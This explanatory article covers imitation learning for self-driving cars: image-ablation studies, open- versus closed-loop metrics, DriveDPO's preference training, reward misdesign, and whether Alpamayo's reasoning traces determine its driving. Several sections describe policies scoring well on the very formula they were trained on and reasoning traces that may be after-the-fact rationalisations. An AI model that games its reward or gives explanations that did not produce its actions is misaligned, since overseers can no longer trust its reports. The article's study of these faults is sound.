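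The benchmark is also an imperfect measure of copying. The new goals may simply require harder or rarer manoeuvres. The combined policy received the goal as an input, while MTR's trajectories were only filtered by it, so part of the gain may come from giving the policy the goal directly. Zhou and colleagues did not run MTR with its past motion hidden, which would have isolated the effect more directly. The collision rates also partly reflect the simulator. When the simulated car replayed the human driver's exact movements among traffic that followed simple rules, it collided in 17.6% of the recorded scenarios, because the other vehicles no longer moved as they had in the recording.

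### Driving with the picture removed

A more direct way to test whether a policy uses its camera input is to remove the image. He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, did this to Impromptu-VLA, an openly available three-billion-parameter model. The model receives one image from a forward camera and a text prompt describing the car's current state and its motion over the previous three seconds. The researchers kept the prompt and trained weights unchanged, and either removed the image, replaced it with random noise, reduced its detail, or rearranged its tokens.

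They ran each version through two tests. The open-loop test used nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, and measured the average distance between the planned and the human path one, two and three seconds ahead. The closed-loop test used NeuroNCAP, a simulator that creates dangerous situations, for instance by placing a stationary vehicle in the car's path. Its main score is higher for safer driving, and He and colleagues tightened it so that leaving the drivable area counted as a collision. They ran every scenario 30 times. This is a selection of what He and colleagues found:

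| Visual input | Open-loop path error | Closed-loop safety score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal image | 0.311 m | 1.555 | 76.6% |
| Random noise | 0.323 m (+3.9%) | 1.471 (−5.4%) | 73.7% |
| No image | 0.333 m (+7.1%) | 1.328 (−14.6%) | 79.3% |
| Image detail cut by 90% | 0.319 m (+2.6%) | 1.066 (−31.5%) | 85.0% |
| Position labels shuffled | 0.317 m (+1.9%) | 1.310 (−15.8%) | 81.4% |
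| Larger blocks shuffled | 0.325 m (+4.5%) | 1.680 (+8.0%) | 73.1% |

When the model was given no image, its planned path was on average only 2.2 centimetres further from the human driver's, so a model can score almost as well in this open-loop test without images as with them. Three seconds of past motion are enough to predict most of an ordinary drive, and copycat policies rely on this shortcut.

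The closed-loop scores changed more, but the ranking of the results is more informative than the percentages, which are not directly comparable because one measures distance and the other safety. Removing the image increased the open-loop error the most and blurring it had a much smaller effect, yet blurring was far more harmful in closed-loop driving. Shuffling larger blocks made the open-loop error worse but improved the safety score. An engineer choosing between these versions by open-loop error alone would often have picked the more dangerous one.

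In one example, a stationary vehicle stood on the path the human driver had taken in the original recording. The model began to slow down when given the normal image, but without the image, the car continued close to the recorded path, towards the obstacle. The car's past motion contained no information about the vehicle's presence.

The study tests only one model, Impromptu-VLA, which drives poorly. It collided in about three quarters of the scenarios even with normal vision, so there was limited room for it to get worse. When random noise replaced the image, it collided slightly less often but left the drivable area more often. He and colleagues suggest that the block-shuffled images made the model drive more cautiously, but they did not test this explanation. Their tables give no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. One test uses ordinary driving and the other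 uses staged dangers, so closing the loop doesn't fully account for the contrast between them. A larger model with several cameras might depend on its images much more. Asking a model to explain its driving wouldn't settle whether it relies on its images, since the explanation can mention an obstacle that had no effect on the trajectory.

### How much open-loop scores are worth

Other models show the same pattern. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) compiles open-loop and closed-loop results on Bench2Drive, a benchmark that runs in the CARLA driving simulator. A closed-loop run succeeds if the car reaches its destination without a collision or a traffic offence. The model UniAD-Base had an average open-loop error of 0.73 metres and succeeded on 16% of routes. TCP-traj had a larger error, 1.70 metres, but succeeded on 30%.

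The two measures are somewhat related. AD-MLP, the model with the largest open-loop error, failed on every route, and DriveTransformer, the one with the smallest, succeeded on 35%. A very high error is a warning sign, but a low error is little help in predicting how a policy will behave once its own decisions affect the situations it faces.

Huang and colleagues also changed what the network learns to copy. They argue that a human path contains noise, such as small wobbles and personal habits, and that a network trained to reproduce the whole path will learn false causes. Their system replaces points on the human path with points on the lane centre where the two are close. It also learns to choose a suitable lane, and is penalised when its plan overlaps with the predicted position of another road user. The full system succeeded on 49% of routes, compared with 15% for VAD-Base, the model it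 builds on.

One version dropped the imitation objective. Its paths were 2.89 metres from the human ones on average, compared with 0.87 metres for the same network trained by imitation, so an open-loop test would have ranked it lower. Yet it succeeded in 33% of merging and overtaking scenarios, while the imitation-trained network succeeded in 15%.

This remedy has drawbacks. The full system had the lowest comfort score in the comparison, 12, while VAD-Base scored 46. The method may also discard some deliberate behaviour as noise. For example, people want a car to learn to move slightly off the centre of the lane to give a cyclist more room, as a human driver might.

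### Hiding the past, correcting mistakes and practising

The simplest defence against copying is to hide the car's past motion during training. Zhou and colleagues cite ChauffeurNet, a driving network trained with its record of past positions removed from half of the examples, so that it had to use other evidence. De Haan and colleagues tried a similar technique, which helped in both of their simple control tasks but in only one of three Atari games. A policy also needs to know how fast the car is going to judge when to brake, so hiding too much past motion fixes one fault but creates another. *GABRIL* (2025) takes a less drastic approach, using records of where people looked to guide what the network relies on.

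Corrective data in the style of DAgger addresses both failures. When the policy fails to brake for a pedestrian, an expert labels the scene "brake" even though the dashboard light is off. After enough of these examples, the light no longer predicts the label. Such examples are hard to collect because, as De Haan and colleagues point out, it may not be possible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations that a half-trained policy creates. Supervised cars offer a partial substitute, because each time a person takes over from the software, the car records a situation the policy reached and the person's response to it. But these recordings miss errors that the supervisor did not notice.

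Closed-loop training does not need an expert at every step. A network that waits for the brake light would crash in simulation and lose reward, so closed-loop training is the most direct remedy for both failures if the simulator and the reward are good enough. In the work of Zhou and colleagues, they evidently were not. Preference training, in which the policy learns from comparisons between trajectories, is another way to go beyond copying.

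### Whether more data would be enough

The main counterargument is that these problems shrink as models and datasets grow. This has some merit, since classical theory predicts that imitation error should vanish with unlimited data, and a lower error rate reduces drift even under the worst-case formula. But lowering the bound in the earlier example from 36 to 0.06 without corrective data would require the error rate to fall by a factor of 600, to about one in six million decisions.

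For causal confusion, the kind of data matters more than the amount. In the tests by de Haan and colleagues, networks with the misleading cue either needed many more demonstrations to catch up or never did. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) found that an ordinary robot imitator's success rate was 0.23 when irrelevant objects in the scene changed, while a version that learned to ignore those objects reached 0.88. Training on deliberately varied scenes could produce similar results, but it took much more data, and variation that strayed too far from the test conditions brought little benefit. More driving data can therefore help if it breaks the link between the false cue and the action, but not if the brake light still comes on every time the driver brakes.

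Some causes are missing from the recordings. A driver may slow down because of a siren that the car's sensors did not pick up. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, explain that when hidden factors like this influence the expert, the expert's policy generally cannot be recovered from demonstrations without further assumptions. Their method assumes, among other things, that random disturbances stop having an effect after a known number of steps. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) reports that in simulated robot tasks, ordinary imitators' success rates fell almost to zero when such hidden influences changed after training. Methods that adjusted for these influences kept much more of their performance, but adjustment alone did not make every method work in larger tasks.

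None of these robotics experiments involved cars, and a commercial fleet records far more varied situations than a laboratory does. Training at that scale may well have removed the cruder shortcuts from the best driving systems. To show this, a developer would need to report closed-loop results in situations where the car's past motion suggests one action and the scene ahead requires another.

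## DriveDPO: training a driving policy on preferences

Imitation learning usually penalises a planned path by its distance from the human one, regardless of direction. If the car in front brakes hard, a plan that stops two metres short of where the human driver stopped is usually harmless, while one that stops two metres further on may hit the car, yet both receive the same penalty. In *DriveDPO*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use such cases to argue that a policy also needs to learn which of two human-looking plans is safer.

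Chatbot developers usually train a second network on people's comparisons and use it to score answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out this network and trains the model directly on pairs of outputs, raising the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one.

The method works for driving if the policy assigns a probability to each trajectory it might follow, as a language model does to each possible answer. But developers still need a way to decide which of two trajectories is better. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) calls the construction of these preference pairs the central design choice. DriveDPO constructs its pairs with a formula based mainly on the scoring rule of NAVSIM, a public benchmark.

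### NAVSIM and the PDM score

NAVSIM tests policies on recorded city driving, with about 103,000 moments for training and 12,000 for testing. According to *FlowR2A* (2026), NAVSIM keeps only scenes in which the car's past motion doesn't directly reveal its future path, so a policy that just copies past motion should do badly.

The policy receives the scene at one moment and plans the next four seconds. A simulator then moves a model of the car along the plan while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. *NAVSIM* (2024) presents this as a compromise because the replay can detect collisions and measure progress, which a comparison with the human path cannot, but the other road users don't react to the car. *S2Planner* (2026) adds that the policy plans only once, so the result describes a single four-second plan rather than sustained driving.

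The simulator's measurements go into the Predictive Driver Model score, or PDM score:

PDM score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 5 × EP + 2 × C) ÷ 12

Each part lies between 0 and 1. *ReactDrive* (2026) defines them as follows:

- NC (no at-fault collisions) drops if the car causes a collision.
- DAC (drivable-area compliance) drops if the car leaves the drivable area.
- TTC (time to collision) drops if the car comes within a set time of hitting something.
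- EP (ego progress) measures how far the car gets along its route. The yardstick is a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed.
- C (comfort) drops if the car accelerates, jerks or turns too sharply.

A plan that avoids any danger, covers 80% of the reference distance and is comfortable scores (5 + 4 + 2) ÷ 12, or about 0.92. If the same plan left the road, DAC would be 0 and so would the score. Researchers average the scores over all scenes and multiply by 100.

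### From 8,192 candidates to one pair

DriveDPO's network takes in camera and lidar data, the car's speed and acceleration, and a navigation instruction. In each scene, it assigns a probability to every one of the 8,192 trajectories in a fixed set, and the car follows the most probable one. Shang and colleagues obtained this set by grouping similar human paths from the training data.

In the first stage of training, the researchers calculate how probable each trajectory ought to be. They measure its distance from the path the human driver took and convert the distances into similarities that add up to 1, with nearer paths getting more. They also run every trajectory through the simulator to obtain its PDM score. The target is proportional to a product of the two:

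target probability ∝ similarity^0.1 × PDM score

The small exponent makes similarity count for much less than the PDM score. Halving the PDM score lowers the target about as much as moving all eight points of a trajectory 2.5 metres away from the human path. A trajectory with a PDM score of zero should get no probability, even if it is almost identical to the human one.

In the second stage, the researchers draw 1,024 trajectories according to the network's current probabilities. The one with the highest target becomes the preferred trajectory. From those with a PDM score below 0.3, they reject the one closest to the human path. In a tight overtaking manoeuvre, for example, the rejected path might run off the edge of the road but follow the driver's line so closely that an imitation loss would barely penalise it. Shang and colleagues found that rejecting the trajectory with the lowest target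 instead gave pairs that were too easy to teach the network much.

### The update

For each pair, training reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(w) ÷ π_ref(w) ) − log( π(l) ÷ π_ref(l) ) ] )

Here *w* is the preferred trajectory and *l* is the rejected one. π(w) is the probability that the network currently gives to *w* in this scene, and π_ref(w) is the probability from a fixed reference policy, usually a copy of the network from before preference training. The logarithms are natural. σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, which is 0.1 in DriveDPO, scales the comparison.

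Suppose that, relative to the reference, the log-probability of the preferred trajectory has gone up by 2 and that of the rejected one has gone down by 3. The preferred trajectory is now about 7.4 times as probable as it was, and the rejected one has about a twentieth of its earlier probability. The margin and the loss are:

margin = 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5

loss = −log σ(0.5) ≈ −log 0.622 ≈ 0.47

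Before the first update, the policy matches the reference, so the margin is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. The pair has less influence on the weights as the margin grows. At a margin of 0.5, that influence is about a quarter weaker than at the start. If β were 1 instead of 0.1, the same changes to the policy would have brought the loss below 0.01, and the pair would have almost no further effect.

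The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes. If the preferred trajectory's log-probability fell by 1 and the rejected one's fell by 6, the loss would again be 0.47, although the policy would be less likely to choose the better trajectory. The lost probability would go to other trajectories, which might be good or bad. Shang and colleagues limit this risk by keeping the first-stage target as an extra loss and by penalising drift from the reference.

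### What the preference stage added

On NAVSIM, Shang and colleagues compared DriveDPO with more than a dozen other systems, including these:

| Policy | Learns from | PDM score |
|---|---|---|
| Network without cameras or lidar | Human paths | 65.6 |
| Transfuser | Human paths | 84.0 |
| WOTE | Human paths and rules | 88.0 |
| DiffusionDrive | Human paths | 88.1 |
| DriveDPO, first stage only | Human paths and rules | 88.8 |
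| PDM-Closed, given the true scene | Hand-written planner | 89.1 |
| DriveDPO, both stages | Human paths and rules | 90.0 |
| Human driver | | 94.8 |

The network without cameras or lidar does far worse on NAVSIM than the others. NAVSIM is therefore better at detecting policies that ignore the scene than the open-loop test in which removing the image increased the error by 2.2 centimetres.

Most of DriveDPO's advantage over imitation came before the preference stage. When Shang and colleagues ran the first stage on human paths alone, the policy scored 82.5. Adding the PDM score raised that by 6.3 points, and the preference stage added 1.2 more. Training on the rules alone gave 87.2, but the policy's collision score fell to 95.3, compared with 97.6 for human paths alone. The researchers attribute this to aggressive driving. Similarity to a human driver therefore still helped restrain the policy,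 despite having a small exponent.

The choice of rejected trajectory also mattered. Rejecting the lowest-scoring trajectory gave 89.3, and rejecting the unsafe one nearest the human path gave 90.0. Shang and colleagues write that the second method improves on the first by 1.2 points, but the difference in their results is 0.7. The 1.2-point gain is over having no preference stage. Their tables give no margins of error.

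A more serious limitation is that DriveDPO is trained on the PDM score, the same formula used to evaluate it. Its score of 90.0 shows that the method is good at raising the PDM score, which is weaker evidence of safety than a good result on an independent test. On the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive, DriveDPO succeeded on 30.6% of 220 routes, compared with 30.0% for the older system TCP, a difference of about one route. Its comfort score was 27, compared with 46 for VAD. The system by Huang and colleagues succeeded on 49% of the routes.

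Others have reported higher PDM scores. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had already reached 94.0 with TrajHF, a system that generated 100 plans per scene and picked one. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports 94.6 for a model trained on extra simulated scenes. These totals nearly match the human drivers' 94.8, but they don't mean that the systems drive almost as well as people, because a policy can approach or exceed the human total by covering more ground in four seconds. The human drivers lost points almost entirely on progress, where they scored 87.5. TrajHF scored 90.4 on progress but did slightly worse than the humans at avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

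A second version of the benchmark is stricter. Breaking traffic-light rules or driving in the wrong direction now reduces the whole score, and lane keeping and a second comfort measure enter the average (*SparseDriveV2*, 2026). The benchmark also tests policies in synthetic follow-up scenes with the car shifted or rotated, which gives some indication of whether they can recover from drift. Scenes near the endpoint of the policy's first plan count for more (*Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster*, 2026). A plan is not penalised for breaking a rule that the human driver broke in the same scene. This is sensible when the driver crossed a line to get round a parked van, but it also excuses a policy that copies a driver's bad habit.

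### When the formula prefers the wrong thing

DriveDPO trains a driving policy on preferences without having people compare trajectories. The recorded drivers' paths influence the result, but most of the signal comes from the benchmark's designers, who gave progress the same weight as time to collision and two and a half times the weight of comfort. Preference training then pushes the policy towards that judgement, whether or not passengers or cyclists share it.

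Hand-written rewards can go badly wrong even when each part seems reasonable. Suppose a car is behind a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second. It earns one point for every metre it covers in the next ten seconds and loses 1,000 points for a crash. Waiting behind the cyclist covers 50 metres and earns 50 points. Passing covers 100 metres, but one pass in 50 ends in a crash:

expected reward for passing = 100 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 80

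The risky pass scores higher than waiting. The two options score the same when the crash risk is 50 ÷ 1,000, or 5%, so a designer who thought 1,000 points was a severe penalty has in effect accepted one crash in every 20 passes. Limiting the accepted risk to one in a million would require a penalty of 50 million points.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, used this kind of calculation in eight sanity checks. Four of them identify definite faults. A reward function fails if it rewards a designer's idea of how to drive, such as staying in the lane centre, rather than outcomes, unless the designer can show that this is harmless. It also fails if it contradicts a ranking that people agree on, implies a higher tolerance for risk than people have, or contains a loophole, such as letting the car drive in circles to collect progress points. The other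 four identify warning signs: an outcome is missing from the reward function, the same outcome counts twice, the designers tuned the function by trial and error, or their publication doesn't describe the task fully.

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail. For nine of the ten, they could calculate the total reward for a car that stayed parked and for one that crashed halfway to its destination. In seven, the total was higher for the crash. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American's. Under the strictest, a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for such teenagers would still have counted as acceptable. All nine came from research rather than commercial cars, and one was for a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.

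Designers may choose a low crash penalty deliberately, because an unskilled policy may learn never to move if the penalty is too high. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a competent policy or raising the penalty as the driving improves. Current systems that begin with imitation already have a fairly competent policy, so there is now less reason to keep the penalty low.

The PDM score avoids the crudest fault because NC multiplies everything else, but it does less well on the ranking check. A comfortable plan that makes full progress but comes dangerously close to a collision scores (0 + 5 + 2) ÷ 12, or 0.58. One that keeps a safe distance but makes no progress scores the same, (5 + 0 + 2) ÷ 12, though most people would not consider a near miss and an unnecessary wait equally bad. NC also counts only collisions that occur in the replay, so a reckless pass that happens to avoid one still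 gets full marks on NC.

Finding such faults is slow. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards apart from these manual checks. One of the checks is whether a reward unintentionally encourages bad behaviour, which the review considers impractical to test by hand in a domain as complex as driving.

### Learning from people instead

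The argument for learning from preferences is that people recognise good driving more easily than they can define it. Yang and colleagues point out that fixed rules often miss whether a lane change looks natural or a car gives way at the right moment. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driver who brakes later than a passenger would like. The stop may be safe, but the passenger briefly wonders whether the driver has noticed the hazard. Most people could say which of two stops they preferred, even though few could put a number on that moment of doubt. Among the systems that Yang and colleagues review, DriveCritic trains an evaluator on people's pairwise choices, and TakeAD builds preference pairs from moments when an expert took over from the software.

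Li and colleagues at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and several research institutes developed TrajHF to tune a model's driving style. They used records of drivers taking over from the software to find situations where style matters, then collected 4,489 clips of aggressive human driving. Their model proposes eight plans for each scene and receives a higher reward for plans closer to the aggressive driver's path. The researchers used human comparisons only to evaluate the model, despite the "human feedback" in the paper's title. Five annotators compared plans in 199 scenes without knowing which model had produced each plan. They judged that the tuned model matched the aggressive style at least as well as the original 75% of the time, compared with 65% for a model tuned by ordinary imitation.

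That result shows that the style changed but doesn't establish that the driving remained safe. In one example, the original model stayed behind vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, while the tuned model moved into the opposite lane to pass them with an oncoming vehicle nearby. Li and colleagues report no collision rate for the aggressive version, and the NAVSIM score of 94.0 appears to come from a version without the style tuning.

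In *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model to match individual drivers. Thirty people filled in a questionnaire and drove 20 scenarios in the CARLA simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The model learned to associate each person's profile with a way of driving. The researchers then grouped the drivers by style and checked how often the model's runs for a given person fell into that person's group. They reported results for four drivers, two of whom were not in the training data, and the runs fell into the right group 83% to 92% of the time. With an earlier method, the figure was 25% to 58%. Each percentage is based on only 12 routes, so 92% means 11 out of 12.

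Drive My Way also responds to instructions such as "I'm in a rush". A language model proposes new weights for safety, efficiency and comfort, and experts review them. Compared with conservative instructions, aggressive ones cut the average travel time from 47 to 27 seconds, but also lowered the share of successful routes from 71.6% to 67.4%. The aggressive setting also lowers the time to collision that counts as safe in the reward, so other road users, who had no say in the instruction, lose part of their safety margin.

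A passenger may also care about where the car ends up. *From Human Intention to Action Prediction* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced Intention-Drive, a benchmark of goals stated in ordinary language, such as parking next to a particular building. The baseline model collided in only 2.1% of scenarios and stayed within 1.35 metres of the human path on average, but it met the stated goal without a collision in just 35.6%. A car can drive smoothly and avoid collisions without doing what its passenger asked. The 35.6% figure is provisional, since the paper describes the work as in progress and covers only one model. A vision-language model wrote the goals from recorded drives, and an automated check that also used a vision-language model judged whether the car had met them.

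### What raters cannot see

The annotators in the TrajHF study compared plans that no car had driven. Anyone comparing such plans has to imagine how other road users would respond, whereas someone comparing two chatbot answers can read both in full, though the consequences of following them may be harder to judge. Passing a cyclist may look skilful because the oncoming car seems far away, but whether it is safe depends on that car's speed and on whether the cyclist swerves. People can probably tell from the path alone whether a plan is aggressive, but they partly have to guess whether it is safe. If raters consistently underestimate a danger, collecting more comparisons will reinforce the mistake.

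Takeover records have a similar gap. They show what happened after the person intervened, but not what the car would have done otherwise, so a needless takeover can look like a rescue. In the Drive My Way study, ten evaluators rated runs the policy had completed in simulation, so they could see the outcomes. But Wang and colleagues asked them how closely each run resembled the driver's own, not how safe it was. Developers could also show raters a predicted outcome for each plan, as world models such as ReSim make possible, but their judgement would then depend on the prediction's accuracy.

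Knox and colleagues also point out that there is no apparent way to verify a learned reward without already knowing the right one. They propose applying their sanity checks to learned rewards too. These checks would catch an evaluator that scores a crash above staying parked, but not one that learned to score unsafe passes highly because they looked safe to its raters.

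## Alpamayo: does the stated reasoning determine the driving?

A driving policy that explained its plans would give engineers and regulators more to judge than the planned path alone. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 generates a short reasoning trace about the scene before it plans a path, and NVIDIA presents these traces as explanations of the vehicle's specific decisions. A trace can explain a decision only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the action. NVIDIA's results suggest that learning to write traces improves the driving somewhat, but they do not establish whether the traces determine the path. Later experiments suggest that the traces influence the path only weakly.

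### From camera images to a path

Alpamayo-R1 joins two networks. The first is Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that NVIDIA trained on 3.7 million questions and answers about the physical world. In most of the published experiments, it receives images from only two forward-facing cameras. It sometimes also receives a route instruction. From these inputs, it generates the reasoning trace one token at a time.

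The second network, the action decoder, produces the trajectory by a method called flow matching. In training, it receives a human driver's accelerations and curvatures mixed with random noise, and learns to predict the difference between the two. When driving, it starts from pure noise and improves the plan in small steps, ten by default:

next plan = current plan + 0.1 × predicted correction

The decoder bases each correction on the first network's stored intermediate results, which cover the images and the car's motion as well as the trace. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, examined NVIDIA's released code and found no separate interface between reasoning and action. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes the same connection. A pedestrian in the image can therefore affect the path without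 appearing in the trace, and nothing in the design forces the path to follow the trace.

When the model proposes several trajectories, it normally generates a new reasoning trace for each. Jeon and colleagues made all the trajectories share one trace and found that they were not meaningfully less varied. The wording may have little effect on the path, or the separate traces for a scene may mostly have the same meaning.

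Generating the reasoning trace takes most of the computing time. On a high-end NVIDIA graphics card, the model takes 99 milliseconds, 70 of which are spent generating 40 tokens of reasoning. A version without reasoning takes 29 milliseconds. On a different NVIDIA computer, Jeon and colleagues measured about 250 milliseconds just for preparing the inputs, a step that NVIDIA's breakdown doesn't list. The 99-millisecond figure therefore depends heavily on the hardware and on what the measurement includes.

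### Teaching a model to give reasons

NVIDIA found that existing collections of driving explanations were often vague ("be cautious") or cited irrelevant details, such as sunny weather. Some cited events that happened after the decision, because annotators had watched the whole clip. NVIDIA designed its "Chain of Causation" data to prevent these problems. Human annotators first watch the two seconds before a decision and list what could have influenced it, such as a red light or a stopped car. They then watch the next six seconds and choose at most one speed decision and one steering decision from fixed lists, such as "yield" or "lane change". Their explanation may use only the factors they already listed and any applicable route instruction or traffic rule.

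The collection has 700,000 video segments. People label or verify roughly a tenth of the data, and large models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 label the rest. NVIDIA also used GPT-5 to check the labels through true-or-false questions, and GPT-5's assessments matched those of human evaluators 92% of the time.

The method keeps later events out of the explanations, but the annotators still have to infer why the driver braked, so their text is a plausible reconstruction of the driver's reasons. A network that imitates this text learns to write plausible reasons, which may or may not be the reasons for its own driving.

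Training has three stages. In the first, the network learns to output trajectories as well as text. In the second, it learns by imitation to produce the Chain of Causation text and the human driver's path. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, a model after this stage may cite causes that aren't in the scene, or plan a path that contradicts its explanation.

The third stage is reinforcement learning. For each scene the model generates a group of traces with trajectories, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more probable. The reward has three parts:

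- A large reasoning model grades the trace from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the reference explanation.
- A rule checks whether the trace and the trajectory agree. Software converts the trajectory into simple motions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and compares them with the behaviour described in the text. The reward is 1 if both speed and steering match, and 0 if either doesn't or if the software can't interpret the text.
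- The trajectory loses points for distance from the human path, collisions and jerky motion.

NVIDIA tested different combinations on the smallest version of the model, which has half a billion parameters, or weights. *Alpamayo-R1* reports these results:

| Training | Reasoning grade | Reasoning-action consistency | Path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
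| Reasoning reward added | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Reasoning and consistency rewards added | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Reasoning, consistency and safety rewards added | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

NVIDIA's reported 37% improvement in consistency is the rise from 0.62 to 0.85. The second row shows that rewarding the reasoning alone improved the explanations but made them match the driving less often, so someone who read only the traces would have concluded that the model had improved.

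The reasoning grades come from the same critic that supplied the reward, and the consistency score appears to use the same rule as the training. The model improved on the measures it was trained to improve, as DriveDPO did on the PDM score. Training can also raise the consistency reward either by making the path follow the text or by making the text describe the path the network would have planned anyway, and the reward doesn't distinguish between the two.

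### How much the driving improved

To find out whether reasoning helps, NVIDIA compared Alpamayo-R1 with the same model trained on the same clips to output only trajectories. On difficult recorded scenes, each model proposed six trajectories and was scored by the error of the one closest to the human path over about six seconds. With reasoning, this error fell from 0.994 to 0.868 metres, which is the source of the "up to 12%" improvement in planning. On more ordinary scenes, it fell by about 5%.

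A third version generated only short labels for its intended motions before the trajectory. Its error on the difficult scenes was 0.928 metres, so it achieved about half of the gain without stating any causes. The measure also understates the error to expect in driving, because a car has to choose one of the six trajectories without knowing which is closest to what a human would do.

NVIDIA ran the closed-loop comparison in AlpaSim, a simulator that rebuilds recorded drives and generates new views when the car leaves the recorded path. As in NAVSIM, other road users only repeat their recorded movements. Across 75 demanding 20-second scenarios, the share in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11% (a 35% reduction), and the share with close encounters fell from 4% to 3% (25%).

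With reasoning, the car left the road in about 8 scenarios instead of 13, and had close encounters in about 2 instead of 3. NVIDIA gives margins of 2 to 3 percentage points on each rate, so the change in close encounters could easily be chance. The evidence for fewer road departures is somewhat stronger. But NVIDIA excluded events more than four metres from the recorded path, where the simulated images become unreliable, so the results could omit some of the worst departures. When it also excluded close encounters in which another vehicle came up from behind, the average distance between events was almost the same for both models, at 0.87 kilometres with reasoning and 0.86 without.

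NVIDIA also drove a test vehicle through city traffic without human intervention, which shows that the model can run in a car. NVIDIA reports no distance or number of trips, so readers can't estimate how often the model fails.

NVIDIA released a ten-billion-parameter version, Alpamayo 1, in January 2026. According to IT-Online's *Nvidia’s Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026), it is meant as a teacher for training smaller models rather than as software to run in the car. The later Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters and accepts up to seven cameras. Its trajectory decoder still works from the model's internal representation rather than from the text alone. NVIDIA tested it on 913 simulated scenes, a much larger sample than the earlier 75, though the two sets of results are not directly comparable. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within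 Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) covers how to run reasoning models on a car's limited computing power.

### Useful reasoning and faithful reasoning

NVIDIA's comparison tests whether reasoning improves the driving. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning that does so "functional" and distinguishes it from faithful reasoning. A trace can be functional without being faithful. For example, learning to write about pedestrians could make the network better at detecting them, which would improve the path even if the decoder ignored the words.

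To see whether stated reasoning and driving go together, the researchers ran an Alpamayo model on 200 recorded scenes, using versions from before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator looked at the image and both versions' reasoning traces, and judged whether the traces differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version's path was closer to the human driver's, separately for sideways position and for distance along the road.

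Sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the newer trace was better than the older one, but it often improved when neither trace fitted the scene, and even when the older trace was better. When the two traces were alike, accuracy along the road improved by similar amounts whether or not the reasoning fitted the scene. Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning quality and driving inconclusive.

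The study is small, with 200 scenes across six categories (about 33 in each on average), and the paper describes only one annotator. It measures how close the path is to a human's in recordings, not how safe it is. Since part of Alpamayo's reward is for the trajectory itself, the path can improve without any change in the text. The result is a good reason not to assume that a model that drives better also explains itself better, but it doesn't show that the traces have no effect.

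Marco Pavone, one of the paper's two senior authors, also leads NVIDIA's autonomous vehicle research group, which gives him no obvious reason to exaggerate a weakness in Alpamayo. However, the paper also introduces a new training method and compares it favourably with Alpamayo, so its authors have an interest in showing that existing methods fall short.

### The fallen tree

Foutter and colleagues give the example of a tree that has fallen across the car's lane. The model writes that the next lane is clear and that the dashed centre line permits crossing, and it plans a lane change. Text and path agree, so the plan would pass a consistency check like NVIDIA's. But at least three kinds of policy could have produced it, and they behave differently once someone alters the image or the text:

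| What produces the path | Tree removed from the image | Tree kept, text changed to "stay in lane" |
|---|---|---|
| The written reasoning | Car goes straight | Car stays in its lane |
| The image directly, with the text produced alongside | Car goes straight | Car still changes lane |
| A habit, such as drivers in the training data usually changing lane here | Car still changes lane | Car still changes lane |

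If the written reasoning produces the path, the two will agree, so a mismatch shows that the reasoning is unfaithful. Consistency is therefore necessary for faithfulness, but it isn't sufficient, because all three policies in the table give matching text and paths in the original scene. Foutter and colleagues prove that even passing a set of perfect consistency checks isn't sufficient. A policy could pass every check while computing its path without using the text, which would then be a rationalisation.

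Removing the obstacle, which Foutter and colleagues describe as a direct test of faithfulness, exposes a policy that acts from habit, but a policy that computes its path directly from the image also passes. Their stricter test overwrites a step of the reasoning. Replacing "lane keeping" with "turn right" should make the trajectory turn right, and the original scene should have no other way to restore the old plan. They consider this test generally impractical to use directly as a training objective and did not run it on Alpamayo.

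Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran a version of it on four driving models, including Alpamayo-R1 and its successor Alpamayo 1.5. They took each model's own trace and negated the decision, had another model rewrite it, or substituted a decision from a different scene. In one example, "stop to yield to the pedestrian" became a statement that the path was clear. They then let the model plan a trajectory from the altered text and the original images. Any change of wording can shift the path slightly, so they also tested a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

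effect of the meaning = path change after the edit − path change after the paraphrase

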